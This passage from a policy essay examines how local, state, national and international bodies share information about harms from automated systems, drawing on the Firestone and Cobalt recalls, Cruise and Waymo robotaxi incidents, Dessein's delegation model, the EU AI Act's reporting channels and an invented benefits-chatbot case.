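NHTSA needed the districts to discover the problem and Waymo to explain it. NHTSA's own contribution was the legal power to use that explanation to secure a recall and to question whether the recall had worked. It was also lucky, since a journalist's story, not a report from a local body, prompted the first investigation.

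### Firestone's tyres and a trooper's report

NHTSA has been slow to act on clearer warnings. In July 1998 Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told the agency about 21 failures of a type of Firestone tyre, most of them on Ford Explorers. The tread was peeling off, which made the Explorer, a tall sport utility vehicle, prone to roll over. Boyden later sent more cases. NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station's story prompted public complaints. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

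Twenty-one failures must have seemed a small number among the millions of such tyres on the road. But State Farm insured only about one American car in five, so its 21 claims might have meant roughly 100 across the country. To see that, an official would have needed to know State Farm's market share and have some reason to do the calculation.

Congress responded that autumn with the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular early-warning data, including claims of death and injury, consumer complaints and warranty repairs. They must also report safety recalls abroad, because Ford had been replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries before the American recall. After the Act, NHTSA no longer depended on people like Boyden volunteering what they knew.

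More data did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigated a crash that killed two teenagers in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose air bags had not inflated. The trooper wrote that the ignition switch seemed to have slipped out of the "run" position, which would have disabled the air bags. The trooper was right. NHTSA received the report the same year but opened no investigation, and General Motors did not begin recalling the cars until 2014. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

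The trooper had identified both the harm and its cause, which local witnesses can rarely do when AI is involved. The report had no effect because nobody at the national agency connected it with similar crashes.

### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco's experience with Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, shows that officials can hear a local warning and still decide against it. By early August 2023, the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. The log was almost certainly incomplete. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the city said that reports of stalled cars covered only a fraction of the total, partly because many witnesses would not think to call 911.

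The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, heard from the fire chief the same week it voted. On August 10 it nevertheless allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. DMV officials said the video Cruise showed them the next day ended when the car first stopped. They learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on October 13. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

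Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired found that the company's staff had tried to play the video in meetings with regulators, but internet problems had interfered, and the staff had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Without a second agency to exchange information with, the DMV might have relied on Cruise's incomplete account for longer.

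The national response to the fire department's original complaint came much later. In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

### California's freeway ban

A state can move faster if it controls the permit. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after reports that cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

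California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited Waymo's cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway driving everywhere else, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

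The state acted without waiting for a crash, and its decision affected drivers in three other states. NHTSA would generally have to establish a safety defect before it could order a recall, while the DMV could restrict the permit once it judged the cars an imminent hazard. By acting this quickly, the DMV risks being wrong. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, banning them could lead to more crashes, and the two incidents that prompted the ban are too few to show whether they are safer.

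Austin's school district had asked Waymo for much less, a pause for a few hours on school days. Waymo could refuse because the district had no say over whether the company could operate, and Texas did not yet require driverless cars to have a state permit.

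## How information should flow between the levels

When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, Austin's school district had the video, Waymo had the explanation, and the national road-safety agency had the power to enforce a recall. Transferring legal powers would not have put all three in one office. Reasoning from cases like this, many scholars of government doubt that it helps to ask which level knows most. They think knowledge of a harm is nearly always divided, so a law must specify who has to report what, to whom, and how soon.

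### Overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested part of this view on American police. Around 1970, reformers wanted to merge the many small police forces around big cities. Ostrom and colleagues compared Indianapolis neighbourhoods under the city's large force with similar neighbourhoods next door that had their own small forces. On most measures, including how often residents had been victims of crime and how they rated the police, the small forces did as well or better. Later work on 80 metropolitan areas found that many forces shared crime laboratories and training, which are cheaper to run on a large scale.

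Ostrom concluded that different parts of a service are best handled at different scales, so authorities of several sizes should serve the same area. American food safety already works this way, with county staff interviewing patients and PulseNet comparing bacteria nationally. For AI, a hospital could measure how well its own alarm works while one national laboratory tested the underlying model. Overlap also provides a backup, as when California's DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

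Collecting reports through many agencies can lead to duplication. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them. Some of these requirements duplicate each other, and the results are hard to combine.

Charles Sabel, a law professor, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist, described a more orderly arrangement in 2008, based on how the European Union makes policy. The centre and the local bodies agree on a broad goal and on how to measure progress. Local bodies then choose their own methods. In return, they regularly report their results and defend them before their peers, who may have tried other methods. Everyone revises the goal and the measures in light of what they learn.

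Hospitals could use this plan for sepsis alarms. Each would set its own threshold, as Michigan and Emory did, and publish every year the share of cases its alarm caught and the number of false alerts. A hospital with poor results would have to explain them to hospitals with better ones. The plan depends on everyone measuring the same thing, which is hard, since Epic and Michigan's researchers could not agree on when sepsis begins. Peers may also judge each other leniently if they expect to be reviewed next.

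A centre also has to decide whether to look for problems itself or wait for complaints. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this choice in 1984 to explain how Congress oversees federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work to find violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because most of the effort in a patrol goes into examining conduct that nobody objects to.

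Oversight that relies on complaints works only if people notice the harm. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools and received almost none, but state auditors who looked for violations themselves found many potential ones. Random audits, however, can miss rare faults. An auditor who checks 30 systems at random has a 96% chance of finding a faulty one if one in ten is faulty, but only a 26% chance if one in 100 is. Complaints therefore suit harms that victims can recognise, such as a false arrest, and audits suit harms that are common but invisible to each victim. Detecting harms that are both rare and invisible requires pooled records.

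### When the centre should let the local body decide

A local body that knows more than the centre may also want something different, which gives it a reason to slant its reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares asking the better-informed party for information with handing it the decision. He finds that the centre should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the centre's own uncertainty.

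A numerical version shows why. Suppose the right action is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the local body knows where it is. The centre's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one. The local body prefers an action that is higher than the right one by *b*.

If the centre acts alone, its best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the local body decide, every action is too high by *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.01 when *b* is 0.1.

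Asking for reports has limited value because the centre can't check them. If it believed precise figures, a local body that knew the right action was 0.4 would report 0.5. The centre would learn to subtract 0.1, and the local body would learn to add more. Only vague messages such as "low" or "high" can remain credible. When *b* is 0.1, the local body will honestly report "low" if the right action is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The centre then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right action is exactly 0.3, the local body wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the local body decide.

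The dividing line is at 0.5 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and the local body would always report "high", so its reports carry no information.

| Local bias (*b*) | Local body decides | Centre decides, using reports | Local body decides, up to a limit of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
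| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.27 the local body's reports are worthless, yet the centre still does better by letting the local body decide. Acting alone is better only above about 0.29, and then only slightly. The last column gives the loss if the centre fixes a ceiling in advance and leaves everything below it to the local body. This arrangement beats both alternatives at every bias in the table. A ceiling differs from a veto, which Dessein finds usually leaves the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that a local body facing a veto proposes whatever will be approved, so its knowledge is wasted.

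### How biased is a city about robotaxis?

Suppose 0 means that a state allows robotaxis everywhere at all hours, and 1 means that it bans them. How strict the rules should be depends on how well the cars handle local streets, which a city knows better than the state does. A city whose fire crews have to steer around stalled cars, but whose residents also ride in them, might want rules slightly too strict, with *b* around 0.1. In that case the state should let the city decide. A council elected on a promise to get rid of robotaxis might have a *b* of 0.3 or more, and one that courts the companies for jobs might be as far off in the other direction. In either of those cases, the state does better to set limits in advance.

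These numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured *b* for a real city, but they still help to interpret actual laws. In the model, Texas's ban on city rules for driverless cars is the best policy only if every city is badly biased or knows nothing useful. Austin's bus cameras are evidence that at least one city does know something useful.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI:

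- Reports can be checked. A school district that sends video can't exaggerate much, so its reports are worth more than the model allows.
- The local body doesn't know the right answer. Austin could see cars passing buses but not the software fault behind it, and the company that could see the fault had a bias of its own.
- Many local bodies report at once, and their reports together may reveal something that none of them knew.
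- Some decisions are a plain yes or no. *Accept or Reject*, a later paper on organisations, finds that with an uninformed centre the two arrangements then come to the same thing, because the centre ends up following the recommendation.

Because of the third omission, a city that is allowed to decide should still have to report. Once it has made its decision, it has less reason to slant its report to get its way, though it may still want to hide a mistake, as Detroit's police might have wanted to.

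### The channels in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already specifies who must inform whom. It applies mainly to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, policing, and deciding who gets public benefits. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines for developers, which are shorter for more serious harms.

| Who reports | To whom | What | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
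| Deployer | The developer, then the national authority | A serious incident it has identified | Immediately |
| Developer | The authority of the country where the incident happened | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| National authority | The European Commission, the EU's executive | Every serious incident reported to it | Immediately |
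| Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The AI Office, a part of the Commission | Serious incidents and what it is doing about them | Without undue delay |

The deployer's duty addresses the problem, shown by the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, that a developer often can't see the harm its system has done. The Act also gives the centre some knowledge of how models are designed. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code, so no national authority has to build that expertise alone.

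Cities and counties appear in this scheme mostly as deployers. Residents can complain to the national authority, but a town that suspects a problem with a local employer's hiring software has no channel of its own for reporting it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed much of it. The rules that define high-risk systems and set developers' and deployers' duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

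The amendments did not change the date of Article 73, which requires developers to report. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet, so it will probably have little practical effect until the end of 2027. The amendments did expressly postpone the deployers' duty. One reason the EU gave was that countries had been slow to set up the national authorities, which means some reports would have had nobody to receive them.

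The amendments also rerouted some reports. Under Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Developers of these systems report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If an American company's representative is in Ireland and its system harms someone in Poland, this provision requires the AI Office to inform Ireland but not Poland.

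A better change gives national authorities a right to a reply. An authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office oversees can ask the Office to look into it, and within four months the Office must either say it will act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must report back on major developments and the outcome. Austin's school district had no such right. Four months is slow, though. If an authority had asked on the day a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta, the reply might not have come until late January, by which time Austin had counted 23 incidents.

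### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

In the 2026 version of their paper, Wei and Heim found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea required incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York has since passed its own law.

Three American proposals would go further. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), by Gailmard and colleagues, would collect reports from developers and from the organisations and people who use their products, beginning small and expanding over time. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by the same team, would at first make reports compulsory only for severe events. CSET would run three channels at once, with compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from journalists, watchdogs and the public. A national authority would set the minimum content of a report,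 because separate state schemes would probably produce data that could not be combined. Agencies and private bodies would then adapt the form to their own fields.

After studying nine industries, Wei and Heim conclude that a reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold someone responsible for them, but seldom does both, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their errors. They suggest a separate system for each aim.

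| Proposal | Who reports | Compulsory? | Who receives or reads the reports | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Developers and users | For severe events, under the writers' separate proposal | Policymakers, industry and users | Early warning of problems, and rules where the evidence shows a gap |
| CSET | Organisations, individuals, journalists and the public | For certain incidents | An independent outside body, such as a government agency | Root causes and safety advice from an investigation board |
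| Wei and Heim, for learning | Staff, companies and users | No | A body that can't punish; it removes names before sharing | Regular feedback on hazards |
| Wei and Heim, for accountability | Companies, and also the public | For severe harm | A regulator | Audits, penalties or orders to correct the fault |

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from errors. American pilots and other aviation workers report their own errors to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that few AI developers would join such a system either, because they compete fiercely and guard their technical details.

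Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. American states require companies to report data breaches, and Wei and Heim cite a study that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to tell the state's attorney general. The study also found that some laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. The exceptions in an AI law's definition of an incident could matter just as much.

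Neither kind of system helps if people complain to the wrong place, and most people complain to whoever is nearest. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. One remedy is a single office like the American National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills and train accidents and passes them to the right agency. A single office would suit AI well, because someone harmed by an AI system can't be expected to know whether the fault lay with the city, the developer or the company that supplied the model.

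All three proposals are weakest in the table's last column, because they offer more to companies and policymakers than to a school district that has sent in 19 videos. The district needs to know that someone received the videos, what that person decided and when the fix took effect. Without that information, it has little reason to send more.

### What sharing costs

Benefit claims contain details of income, illness and family. Removing names doesn't always prevent people from being identified. In a small town, a claimant's age, illness and number of children may be enough. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from disguised data. As with chatbot logs, the full file could stay where it is while a short coded record goes to the higher level of government.

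Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the details a company most wants to protect are often the ones that explain the fault. Manufacturers have also used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. It would do Waymo little harm to let an official from Austin's school district, bound to secrecy, see the confidential national count of school-bus incidents.

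Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If 5,000 towns each sent 20 minor faults a month and each took ten minutes to read, a national office would need about 100 full-time staff to read them. Pesticide reporting deals with this by passing information from local to state to national systems. Similarly, in nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own reporting system before it joins the international one, and lower levels pass on only what others could learn from. But filtering can hide widespread faults. If towns send up only faults they have seen at least three times, a fault that occurs twice in each of 50 towns will never be reported.

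Fear of being sued may hold back more reports than anything else. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may also keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in a lawsuit. But shielding reports from the courts deprives people with valid claims of evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the logs and other records behind it, which a victim could still demand.

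Reporting duties can also overlap. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains how the EU avoids some of this. Banks already report serious computer failures under a financial law, so under the AI Act they would report only AI incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending.

### A benefits chatbot in three towns

An invented case shows what each level of government could add. Suppose many towns use the same chatbot to decide housing benefit claims. Each town handles 1,000 claims a month and normally refuses 200, 10 of them by mistake. Of the people wrongly refused, one in ten appeals and wins. In March the chatbot's developer installs version 5.2, which starts counting a one-off fuel grant as monthly income. Each town now wrongly refuses 20 more people a month.

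1. The towns: In each of three towns in one state, officials overturn three refusals on appeal instead of the usual one. That would happen by chance about one month in twelve, so no clerk has much reason to blame the software. But the clerks know the benefit rules, and they can tell that the refusals were wrong. For each one they send the state a coded record with the date, the software version and the reason for the reversal, along with the month's total of claims. The claimants' files stay in the town.

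2. The state benefits office: Nine successful appeals across three towns would arise by chance less than once in 200 months. Six of the nine involve the fuel grant, and all six came from version 5.2. The office asks the three towns to recheck every refusal in March where the claimant had received the grant. They find 60 mistakes, ten times as many as the appeals had revealed.

3. The national agency: The state can't easily make the developer name its customers elsewhere, but the national agency can. It learns that 40 towns in six states run version 5.2, which suggests about 800 wrong refusals a month. It tells all 40 to have a person review any refusal that involves a fuel grant.

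4. The developer: Engineers run the refused claims through the old version, which accepts them. They trace the error to the general-purpose model inside the chatbot. Its maker had updated it, and the new model sometimes reads a single payment as a monthly one.

5. The international body: A foreign government has no use for a report about American fuel grants. But the same misreading could affect a lender or a tax office in any country that uses the model, so the body sends out a short warning that names the model's version and describes the error. This is far from the kind of emergency that criteria for international escalation are meant to catch.

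6. Back to the towns: The agency tells the towns what went wrong and when the fix arrived. They reopen the refused claims and pay what they owe. They then check the next 300 claims that involve a fuel grant. If they find no wrong refusals, the error rate on such claims is probably below 1%.

Under the EU's rules, even once they apply in full, the case would probably go no further than the town. A system that decides on benefits counts as high-risk, but the town would have to report a problem only after identifying a serious incident. Here that would most likely mean a breach of fundamental-rights law, which three successful appeals wouldn't suggest. The state office in the example found the fault because the towns reported small, ordinary mistakes to it.

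The towns could also have found the fault sooner by patrolling. If each one had rechecked 50 randomly chosen refusals in March, it would have found about seven mistakes on average, instead of the usual two or three. At half an hour per file, the check would have taken one official about three days.
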